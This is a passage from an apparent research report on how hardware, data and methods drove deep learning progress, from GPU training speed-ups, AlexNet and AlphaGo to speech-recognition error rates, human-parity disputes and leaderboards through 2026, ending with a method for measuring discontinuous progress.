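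### How long the Switchboard network would take

With 45.1 million weights, 111 million frames of training speech and six operations per weight per frame, one pass through the Switchboard data takes

45.1 million × 111 million × 6 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ operations

This computation would take about 8 hours at 10¹² operations a second and 35 days at 10¹⁰. These speeds are round, illustrative figures for a well-programmed GPU and a CPU of the period, not measurements from the Microsoft experiment.

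Training usually takes more than one pass through the data, and Google's YouTube network needed about ten. Ten passes for the Switchboard network would take three and a half days at the higher speed and almost a year at the lower one. The step-by-step comparisons that showed the value of depth and neighbouring frames needed a separate training run for each version of the network, so they would have taken several years on one machine at the lower speed.

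Actual programs often ran well below 10¹² operations a second. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) report that their first attempt at a key routine ran at 3 × 10¹¹ operations a second on cards capable of more than three times that. They had to change their network's structure slightly to get close to full speed.

The computation needed for training also grew in proportion to the amount of speech. At Microsoft, Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012) reported that training a network on 2,000 hours of telephone calls took 59 days on a then-modern GPU. The network had a word error rate of 14.4%, compared with 19.6% for a strong Gaussian-mixture system, but few laboratories could wait two months for each result. If the network was the size of the 2011 one, a single pass over that much speech would take about 54 hours at 10¹² operations a second, so most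 of the 59 days must have gone on repeated passes or on running below that speed.

Running the trained network took much less computation than training it. Hinton and colleagues report that a recogniser at first needed 1.6 seconds of CPU time for each second of speech. Storing the weights less precisely and using the processor's fastest instructions reduced this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy, and a GPU reduced it to 0.066 seconds. A company could therefore train the network on graphics cards and run it on the servers it already had.

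### The measured speed-ups

Raina and colleagues timed the pretraining of single layers of different sizes on a million small image patches. The CPU program ran on two cores and used a highly optimised mathematics library, so the comparison was reasonably fair to the CPU.

| Inputs × hidden units | Weights (millions) | CPU, two cores | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
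| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The largest layer has as many weights as the whole Switchboard network. The GPU processed the million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took about 35 hours.

The timings reported by Raina and colleagues suggest that the speed-up grew with layer size mainly because the CPU became less efficient, although the paper attributes the growth to the GPU's efficiency with large matrices. Between the smallest layer and the largest, the GPU's time per weight fell by about 40%, while the CPU's more than tripled. The 72.6-fold speed-up was therefore due largely to the CPU's poor performance on large layers, and a better CPU program might have narrowed the gap. The speed-up was only about tenfold for networks in which each group of units took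 input from just one patch of the image, because those networks require many small matrix products instead of a few large ones.

Even a tenfold speed-up let people train much larger networks. The deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. On the GPU, they could train one with about 100 million weights in around a day, while a CPU would have needed several weeks. They measured only speed, not whether the larger networks were better at recognition.

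Cireşan and colleagues at the IDSIA laboratory in Lugano tested accuracy on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, of which 10,000 are for testing. The best published error rate was 0.39%, from a convolutional network (a design made for images) with pretrained layers. The Lugano group instead used plain fully connected networks with random starting weights and trained them with ordinary backpropagation, which the GPU made 40 times faster.

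To keep networks with millions of weights from overfitting, the program distorted all the training images again before every pass, so a network was rarely trained on the same image twice. It rotated, stretched and sheared the images, and added a wobble that imitates small, uncontrolled hand movements. The best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train and had an error rate of 0.35%. At a fortieth of the speed, training would have taken about six months.

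The new network beat the old record by only four test images in 10,000, with 35 errors against 39, and that gap could easily be luck. The more interesting result is that such a simple network could match the elaborate ones. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Distorting the images was an older idea, which other researchers had used to reach a 0.40% error rate in 2003, but with a GPU the group could apply it to much bigger networks. Larger and deeper networks were not always better. For example, one with nine hidden layers and 8.9 million weights had an error rate of 0.44%. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports that the group reduced the error rate to 0.31% a year later by combining several networks.

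### AlexNet

By then, programs could recognise handwritten digits with few errors, but they still made many errors on photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2006. From 2010 its organisers held an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if none was right. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% of the photographs wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

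Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network later called AlexNet. It took raw pixel colours as input. The first five layers were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit looks at a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter that responds to vertical edges can therefore detect them anywhere in the image. Max-pooling followed some of these layers. It keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so an object can shift a little without changing the result much. Three fully connected layers came next, ending in a softmax over the 1,000 categories.

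The network had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, and it trained for about a week on two Nvidia GPUs. Convolution suits GPUs especially well because they can apply a filter at many positions at once. Raina and colleagues had already measured a speed-up of more than 100 times for convolution, although the CPU programs they used for that test were less carefully optimised than those in their main comparison.

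The team also used rectified linear units to speed up learning and dropout to reduce overfitting, and it considered both choices important. Dropout, a new method at the time, switches off a random half of the units in the fully connected layers for each training example, so a unit cannot rely on a few particular other units.

ImageNet (2012) published the official scores. AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% when trained only on the supplied images and 15.3% when trained with extra ones. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, so AlexNet made 37% fewer errors when trained only on the supplied images. In a second task, where programs also had to mark where the object was, the error rates were 34.2% for AlexNet and 50.0% for the next team, from Oxford. A later ImageNet analysis found AlexNet ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories. The 16.4% entry averaged the predictions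 of five networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18% on the validation images, which would still have won easily.

The losing entries looked a lot like speech recognisers from before 2010. They started from hand-designed descriptions of edges, colours and textures, compressed these into a long list of numbers for each image, and trained a simple classifier on the lists. The Oxford team even used a mixture of 1,024 Gaussians for the compression.

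Yann LeCun, who had pioneered convolutional networks in 1989, explained the result in a 2013 email that Grace printed. He described the method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)" and wrote that the team succeeded because it had an extremely efficient GPU implementation. A training run took about a week on a single machine, and the team spent eight months trying variations.

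The evidence mostly supports LeCun, though he had an obvious interest in crediting the old method. Every team had the same supplied images, so data alone cannot explain the gap between first and second place. ImageNet's size was still essential, because a network with 60 million weights would have badly overfitted a small collection. LeCun's "few tricks" probably deserve more credit than he gave them, since the winners described dropout as very effective. But finding out which tricks work takes many training runs. If GPUs gave the same fortyfold speed-up as in the digit experiments, each week of training on them would have taken about nine months on a CPU, longer than the team's whole period of experimenting.

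The contest's error rate continued to fall, to 6.7% for the 2014 winner. In early 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported 4.9%, slightly below the estimated 5.1% for a person doing the same task. Because the basic training set was still the one from 2012, most of the later gains came from better network designs and more computing. The Microsoft team, for example, worked out a better scale for the random starting weights, which let it train much deeper networks from scratch.

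### Training without graphics processors

In the same year, Google showed that a laboratory with enough ordinary machines could train very large networks without GPUs. Its researchers trained a network with more than a billion weights on unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and some of its units came to respond to human faces or cats. They then trained it to sort photographs into about 20,000 ImageNet categories. It got 15.8% right, a 70% relative improvement, which implies that the previous best was about 9%. The task was much harder than the contest's, which had 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses.

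*Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) reported that the system used 16,000 computers. Coates and colleagues say it used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines, running for a few days. They thought this was probably more than most deep learning researchers could get. As an alternative, they trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Its best face-detecting unit told faces from other images 88% of the time, compared with 65% for guessing.

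GPUs were therefore not necessary in 2012, but doing without them took about 300 times as many machines. Krizhevsky and his colleagues needed two graphics cards, while only a few companies could have done this kind of research on CPUs.

GPUs were difficult to combine across machines, however. A neural network with 250 million weights takes up a gigabyte. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending that much data over an ordinary office connection would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image. They had to buy much faster connections, of the kind used in supercomputers, and give each GPU its own part of the neural network so that less data had to move.

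With 16 machines they could train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days, but it did worse than their smaller network. Its best unit for faces was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network, and its best unit for cats was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.0%. In *Increasing Deep Neural Network Acoustic Model Size*, Maas, Hannun and colleagues (2014) used several GPUs to train speech networks about ten times the usual size. With 300 hours of Switchboard calls, the bigger networks fitted the training speech better but improved little on the test. With 2,000 hours, the extra size reduced errors. In these two experiments, at least, more hardware did little good without more data or a better method, although Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that deep learning's success was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware".

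### Traffic signs and drug molecules

Before AlexNet, the Lugano group had beaten people at a narrow visual task. In a 2011 contest to identify German traffic signs in photographs, its program got 99.46% right, Markoff reports. The best of 32 human participants got 99.22%, and the human average was 98.84%. The contest was new, so there was no earlier record to compare with. Like AlexNet, the winning program used convolutional networks, an old method that GPUs had made fast enough to be useful. It beat the best person by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and recognising a cropped picture of a sign is far easier than noticing one from a moving car.

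The result of the drug company Merck's 2012 contest is harder to explain by computing power or data. Entrants had to predict which molecules would be effective drug agents from descriptions of their chemical structure. Each of the 15 data files covered thousands of molecules, which is little for a neural network. A team of Hinton's students entered at the last minute and won first prize without using specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. Anthony Goldbloom, whose company Kaggle ran the contest, said it was the first time deep learning had won, and that he would not have expected it to win on that data set. The method seems to explain the win, but first place alone is weak evidence of how much better it was, since such contests are often close.

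### Translation, Atari games and Go

Neural networks took longer to set records in translation, where the established systems worked phrase by phrase, using statistics from millions of sentence pairs. In 2014 Sutskever, by then at Google, and two colleagues trained a network that took in an English sentence word by word and then produced a French translation. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.3 on the same test, but the best one scored 37.0. Neural systems passed 37.0 within about a year, and in late 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based translator with a neural one that made about 60% fewer errors in the company's own tests. Hinton told VentureBeat that he had expected this to take many more years.

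Older translation systems used the same public sentence pairs, so extra data did not produce the early gains. The new method was the main cause, but it would have been impractical on CPUs, since the 2014 network took about ten days to train on eight GPUs.

With Atari video games, the data came from the games themselves. In 2015 DeepMind, a Google company, reported on a program that learned 49 games from only the screen image and the score. It did better than the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. The program combined a convolutional network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. Earlier attempts to combine the two tended to be unstable. DeepMind made training steadier by having the program store past moves and learn from them in random order, so a new method deserves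 most of the credit. The program used experience inefficiently, playing each game for the equivalent of about 38 days.

Go doesn't fit the pattern of old methods made fast, and it is the clearest case of several causes working together. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is the unit of handicap between players), and that faster hardware could account for around half of this. In 2013 the best programs still needed a handicap of several stones against strong professionals. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none without a handicap. It also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

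AlphaGo kept the search method of earlier programs and added convolutional networks to suggest moves and judge positions. The network that suggested moves learned from about 30 million positions in human games, which took around three weeks on 50 GPUs. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random play. It ran on chips that Google had designed for neural networks, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. All its training data came from its own games, so the amount depended only on how much computing DeepMind was willing to use.

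## Speech recognition from 2013 to 2026

Microsoft's first Switchboard hybrid had a word error rate of 16.1% on Hub5'00-SWB in 2011. The record was half that by 2015 and had fallen to 4.3% by 2021. In the same period, researchers learned to train single networks to turn sound into text without a hidden Markov model. The largest collections of transcribed training speech grew from a few thousand hours to 680,000. Microsoft announced in 2016 that its recogniser made no more errors than professional transcribers. IBM disputed this within months, largely because the two companies had measured the transcribers differently.

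### From 8.0% to 4.3%

Saon and colleagues at IBM wrote that by early 2015 several laboratories could easily reach word error rates of 12% to 14% with fairly simple hybrid systems. The table lists the main results that followed.

| Date | Team | WER, Hub5'00-SWB | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | Recurrent and convolutional networks trained jointly on 2,000 hours; neural language model |
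| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | LSTM and deeper convolutional networks |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% | Many networks combined; recurrent language models |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% | LSTM language models; improved LSTM acoustic models |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | Still deeper convolutional networks; five neural language models |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | One more type of network; language model covering the whole conversation |
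| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | Four networks that map sound directly to text, combined |

The 2011 network scored each frame from a fixed window of 11 frames. A recurrent layer also receives its own output from the previous frame:

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at frame t, and W and U are tables of weights. Sounds from well before the current frame can therefore affect its score. This influence fades quickly in a simple recurrent layer, so most teams used long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which have extra units that learn when to keep a stored value and when to overwrite it. They usually ran one LSTM forwards through the recording and another backwards. Convolutional layers process the energy in each frequency band over time as an image, in the same way they process photographs.

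*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared these designs at Microsoft. In early versions, a plain deep network had a WER of 13.4%, a bidirectional LSTM 10.3% and a convolutional network 10.4%. Adding a numerical description of each speaker's voice and using a better training criterion lowered these rates to 10.2%, 8.9% and 8.5%, narrowing the gap between the plain network and the other two.

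The first hybrids had left the language model unchanged, and improving it later reduced errors substantially. A recurrent language model uses every earlier word of the sentence, while an n-gram model uses only the last few. Microsoft's recogniser first used an n-gram model to list up to 500 candidate transcripts for each utterance, then rescored the list with neural language models. Rescoring cut the WER of one convolutional system from 8.6% to 6.6%. With 300 hours of training speech instead of 2,000, the same design scored 7.7%. Combining several systems, which in effect vote on each word, brought the final WER to 5.9%. IBM's 2015 results were similar. Its best single acoustic network scored 9.9% and its best joint network 9.3%, and better language models lowered this to 8.0%.

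A month earlier, most of Microsoft's lead had already come from combining systems. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported word error rates of 6.2% for the combined system and 6.9% for the best single system.

The improvements of 2017 were smaller and resulted from many separate changes. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, lowered the WER from 6.1% to 5.5% by adding five neural language models to two older ones. At Microsoft, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, enlarged the vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000, which lowered the WER on their development recordings from 9.90% to 9.78%. They also gave the language model everything both speakers had said so far, which lowered the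 test WER of one version of the system from 6.8% to 6.7%.

These systems took a lot of computing to train. IBM's convolutional network took about 80 days on two graphics cards. Microsoft split the work across many machines and, because the connections between them were slow, rounded each number they exchanged to a single bit. The rounding cut traffic 32-fold, and little accuracy was lost because the program added the rounding error to the next batch. Training time fell from months to between one and three weeks.

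Researchers had used Hub5'00-SWB for so many years that their systems might have come to suit its 40 speakers in particular. IBM therefore also tested on government recordings from 2002 to 2004 that researchers had not used in more than a decade. Its 2017 system had an average WER of about 8% across all the test sets, against 5.5% on Hub5'00-SWB, so the benchmark made systems look better than they were. By 2021 IBM's WER had fallen from 8.3% to 6.3% on the 2002 recordings and from 7.7% to 5.2% on those from 2004, so its systems had also improved on speech outside the benchmark.

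### One network from sound to text

An "end-to-end" recogniser replaces most parts of a hybrid with one network, which learns from recordings and their ordinary written transcripts.

The difficulty is that a transcript doesn't show when each letter occurs in the recording. One solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), has the network output a probability for every letter at every time step, plus a "blank" that stands for no letter. To read off the text, the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. With an underscore for the blank, "s s e _ e _" becomes "see", while "s s e e e _" becomes "se". Many different sequences π give the same text y, and training raises their total probability:

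P(y | x) = Σ_π Πₜ p(πₜ | x)

where the sum covers every sequence that reduces to y. The network thus works out the timing for itself, and nobody has to align the frames beforehand.

The Chinese search company Baidu built its first recogniser of this kind in 2014. *Deep Speech* (2014) reports a WER of 25.9% on the full Hub5'00 test, which combines Switchboard and CallHome, after training on 300 hours of calls. A good hybrid of the time trained on the same calls did much better, scoring 12.6% on Switchboard and 24.1% on CallHome, or about 18% overall. With 2,000 hours of training data, Baidu's network scored 12.6% on Switchboard and 19.3% on CallHome, or about 16% overall.

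Baidu responded by collecting more speech. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained a network with 100 million weights on 11,940 hours of English. Its 11 layers consisted of three convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and a final fully connected layer. It still used a separate n-gram language model when searching for the best text. Some of the training data came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts, so the team used an existing recogniser to cut them into short clips and a classifier to discard bad matches. This reduced the error rate of the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the clips. The team also added background noise to 40% of the training clips. Training took three to five days on 16 GPUs. The same design also worked for Mandarin, with Chinese characters as outputs instead of letters.

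For comparison, Baidu paid online workers to transcribe the same tests. Two people transcribed each clip, and only the better attempt counted.

| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 1992 test | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, clean | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, harder | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55% | 4.85% |
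| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| News text read in real noise | 21.79% | 11.84% |

The network made fewer errors than the workers on clean read speech but almost twice as many on speech from noisy places such as buses and cafes. The near-tie on Indian accents is probably less impressive than it looks, because most of the workers lived in the United States and may have found those accents unfamiliar.

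Later end-to-end systems mostly used an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder writes the text piece by piece. At each step, a mechanism called attention weights each part of the recording. IBM reached its 4.3% by combining four networks of this type with separate language models. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) also trained such networks on only 300 hours of speech and reached 5.0% on Switchboard and 10.0% on CallHome. IBM's 2017 hybrids had scored 5.5% and 10.3% with nearly seven times as much speech. The early end-to-end networks therefore needed so much data largely because the methods were immature.

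### Whisper

Even 12,000 hours is little compared with the captioned audio on the internet. OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of it for Whisper, released in 2022 (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. "Weak supervision" means that nobody checked the transcripts individually. Many were the output of other speech recognisers, so the team wrote rules to remove them, such as discarding text that was all in capitals or had no commas.

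The network was a deliberately standard design, an encoder-decoder transformer built mainly from attention layers, with up to 1.55 billion weights. It processed 30 seconds of sound at a time, cut into the same short overlapping frames that the older recognisers used. Special markers given to the decoder specified the language and whether to transcribe or translate.

Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on public collections without training it on any of them. On clean LibriSpeech audiobooks it had a WER of 2.7%, while the best specialised systems had already reached 1.4%. A version of the earlier network wav2vec 2.0 that had been trained on LibriSpeech also had a WER of 2.7%, but on 13 other tests it averaged 29.3% and Whisper averaged 12.8%. Much of what wav2vec 2.0 had learned from audiobooks did not carry over to meetings or telephone calls.

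Whisper still made more errors than specialized systems on the benchmarks they were built for. Its word error rates were 13.8% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome, about three times IBM's, although the two teams cleaned up the text differently before scoring. Its advantage was that people could use it on new material without retraining it.

### Did machines match people?

In 2016, Microsoft measured human transcription errors by adding the Hub5'00 recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription company. One person transcribed each short clip and a second corrected the result. They got 5.9% of the words wrong on the Switchboard portion of the test and 11.3% on the CallHome portion, compared with 5.9% and 11.1% for Microsoft's recogniser. The Switchboard portion has more than 21,000 words, and the recogniser made about a dozen fewer errors on it than the people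 did.

The machine's tie with professional transcribers depended on counting omitted words as heavily as wrong ones. On CallHome, the transcribers left out 6.5% of the words, most often "I", compared with 3.3% for the machine. The machine substituted a wrong word more often, 6.5% of the time against 4.1%. Without the omissions, the transcribers' error rate would have been 4.8% and the machine's 7.9% on CallHome, and 3.3% and 4.0% on Switchboard.

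IBM suspected that the human error rates were too high, and hired the transcription company Appen to check. Three transcribers, chosen for their past work, each transcribed all the speech, and a fourth checked the results. They knew about the experiment and studied the conventions behind the reference transcripts. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech. After checking, the best of the three had a WER of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's recogniser was close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but far behind on CallHome, at 10.3%, where Saon and colleagues called parity "a distant dream".

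IBM's and Microsoft's estimates of human error differed mostly on CallHome. Even before its transcripts were checked, IBM's least accurate transcriber had an error rate of 6.1% on Switchboard, close to Microsoft's figure, but 8.7% on CallHome, well below Microsoft's 11.3%. IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard isolated clips from one side. Context probably matters more on CallHome, where the speakers are often relatives who share names and stories that an outsider doesn't know.

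IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, so the machine had already been trained on their voices. Microsoft's Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, responded by examining the four speakers who do not. The machine's error rate was higher on these four (7.5% against 5.9%), but so was that of the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%). Since the transcribers had not heard any of the speakers before, the four may simply have been harder to understand. The argument is good, but four speakers are too few to settle the question.

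Stolcke and Droppo also asked how much effort a fair comparison should allow. IBM had tested three transcribers and used the best score. With more transcribers, or a chance to confer, the human error rate would fall further. An earlier study of similar calls had measured disagreement between transcribers at 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful work and 9.6% for quick work. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. A typical machine mistake was to write "uh-huh", which people say to encourage the other person to go on, where the speaker had said "uh", which people usually say when they want to keep talking themselves.

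In August 2017 Microsoft's recogniser reached an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best human transcriber. In 2021 IBM's recogniser matched the best transcriber's 6.8% on CallHome. Tüske and colleagues were cautious about their 4.3% on Switchboard, pointing to the familiar speakers and admitting that they had tuned some settings on the test itself. Their system still made more errors than people did on the recordings from 2002, 2003 and 2004. The gap was small for 2002 (6.3% against 6.0%) and 2004 (5.2% against 4.7%), but larger for 2003.

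The reference transcripts were also less reliable than these close comparisons required. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a linguist correct them. A script had turned every contraction into two words, so a correct "I'm" could count as an error, and most of the corrections reversed this. With the corrected transcripts and fairer scoring rules, the WER of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. The corrections alone removed 1.7 percentage points, twice the difference between IBM's and Microsoft's human error rates. They would presumably have lowered the human error rates too, but nobody in 2017 could have known by how much.

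Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from commercial services. Under the new scoring, two had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, and two others had rates of 11.7% and 13.0%, though merging the two sides of each call may have inflated the higher figures. Microsoft's commercial recogniser had an error rate of 4.5% and cost 3.3 cents a minute, while the best human transcript cost $2.75 a minute. By 2022, a machine could therefore transcribe these calls about as accurately as the best human service for roughly one-eightieth of the price.

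Radford and colleagues made a more basic criticism of parity claims. A person who transcribes a test has usually never practised on recordings from the same collection, but most recognisers have trained on hundreds of hours of them. The test therefore compares people's accuracy on new material with a machine's accuracy on a kind it has already learned. Whisper had no such training, so comparing it with people is fairer. On 25 varied recordings, including broadcasts, calls and meetings, four human services were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. A fifth service, in which people worked with software, was 1.15 points more accurate than Whisper.

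### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Researchers now mostly compare general recognisers across several collections at once. The best-known comparison is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations, in figures updated to 27 March 2026. The main ranking averaged each system's WER over eight English tests, which included audiobooks, company earnings calls, European Parliament speeches and meetings. The scoring ignores punctuation and fillers such as "um", so the averages cannot be compared with the Switchboard series.

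| System | Average WER | Seconds of speech per second of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | not measured |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | 7.44% | 146 |

The most accurate open systems pair a Conformer encoder, which mixes convolution with attention, with a transformer decoder. In six of the top ten, the decoder is a large language model, a network already trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text. These decoders are slow because they produce text one piece at a time. CTC systems are several times faster but less accurate, and the best ranked 34th. Even the slower systems are fast by older standards. Cambridge's 2002 entry ran 320 times slower than real time, while Cohere's system ran 525 times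 faster than real time on a single GPU.

Proprietary models did best on recordings longer than 30 seconds. ElevenLabs had the lowest average error rate, 7.32%, compared with 9.73% for the best open model.

Accuracy improved again in the autumn. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cohere's new model, released on 7 December, averaged a WER of 4.39%, behind only two commercial services. Its predecessor now averaged 6.26%, up from 5.42% in March, probably because Hugging Face had added harder tests. The new model should therefore be compared with the 6.26% figure, which gives a 30% relative reduction in about nine months. *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the Chinese company StepFun cut its WER from 4.7% to 1.7% with one new model, on a different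 set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

### Where recognisers still fail

Recognizing speech from a distance is one of the oldest difficulties. The AMI collection contains meetings recorded with both headsets and a more distant microphone. In 2022 Whisper had a WER of 16.9% on the headset recordings and 36.4% on the distant ones. Echoes and background noise account for part of the difference, and a distant microphone also picks up people talking over each other. Newer models probably do better, and a separate leaderboard now ranks them on distant speech.

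Speech recognisers can fail when several people speak on one channel, even in telephone calls. In two of the CallHome recordings, a second person occasionally spoke on the same line. Microsoft's 2016 system assumed one speaker per line and got 37.5% and 64.7% of the second speakers' words wrong, compared with an average of about 12% for the other speakers.

Accents and dialects also affect accuracy. Whisper's word error rate was 4.0% on TED talks but 16.2% on interviews with speakers of African American English, although the interviews were also less formal. Standard tests long included few speakers from outside North America and Europe. Hugging Face has begun to fill this gap with private recordings that developers cannot train on. The recordings first covered five accents, and in November Bezzam (2026) announced two more in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

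The gap between languages is wider. Trained on the full collection, a medium-sized Whisper model had an average error rate of 9.9% on 12 English tests and 29.2% across the languages of a multilingual test. Whisper generally did better on languages with more training speech, but it did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their amounts of speech would predict. Meta has since released a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. It averaged 8.14% on the leaderboard's English tests in March 2026, worse than Whisper. The leaderboard's multilingual ranking covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The best system there averaged 2.67%, but all five languages have plenty of recorded speech, so the result is little indication of how well systems recognise most of the world's languages.

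Young children's speech is still hard to transcribe. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes an open model built for it that makes about half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. The model's word error rate was 5% for children aged 12 and over, about 10% for ages 5 to 11, and 31% for ages 3 and 4.

A low WER can also hide the errors that matter most to users. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that have to be exactly right, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper large v3 and a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER of about 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87% of the values and Parakeet 79%. Parakeet lost about 125 more values than Whisper, even though it had the lower average WER on the leaderboard in March.

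## Was it a break from the earlier trend?

The lowest word error rate on Hub5'00-SWB fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 16.1% in 2011, and then to 5.1% in 2017. Errors fell faster after the switch to deep networks. This could reflect a jump in level, meaning a one-off gain above the old trend after which progress continues at the old pace, or a change in slope, meaning a lasting change in the yearly rate of improvement.

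The difference matters when extending a trend line into the future. Suppose errors on some test have been falling by 5% a year. One new method cuts them by 30% at once, and they then keep falling by 5% a year. A rival method brings no immediate gain but raises the yearly fall to 15%. The rival makes fewer errors after a little over three years, and less than half as many after ten.

### Measuring a jump in years

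One way to judge the size of a jump is to ask how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the research group did this for technologies as different as ships and image recognition:

jump in years = (gain since the last result ÷ average yearly gain before it) − years since the last result

In an example from AI Impacts, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the time that actually passed, a long standstill followed by sudden catching up to the old trend doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts reports jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years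 large.

The result depends on several choices the researchers make. They use the best result known at each date and require at least two earlier results to establish a trend. They calculate the old rate from the first and last points of a period, not from a line fitted through all of them, and decide case by case whether the earlier progress was linear or exponential. They keep the old trend after a single surprising result, because the gain may be a one-off, and start a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

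### How big was the jump in 2011?

For error rates, the natural logarithm is a convenient scale because equal steps on it are equal relative reductions. Halving the errors counts as 0.69 whether the rate goes from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. On this scale the size of a jump is

J = ln(old error rate) − ln(new error rate)

Microsoft's 2011 network had a word error rate of 16.1% on Hub5'00-SWB, compared with 23.6% for a plain Gaussian-mixture system trained on the same calls. That is a drop of 0.38 in the natural log of the error rate. Hinton and colleagues also compared the network with a more elaborate Gaussian-mixture system, which had an error rate of 17.1%. Measured against that system, the drop is only 0.06.

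An engineer who replaced the Gaussian mixture and left the rest of the recogniser alone gained 0.38, while the gain over what a determined team could already do was 0.06. The contrast is even greater on the calls from the 2003 test, where the jump was 0.39 from the plain system and 0.005 from the elaborate one.

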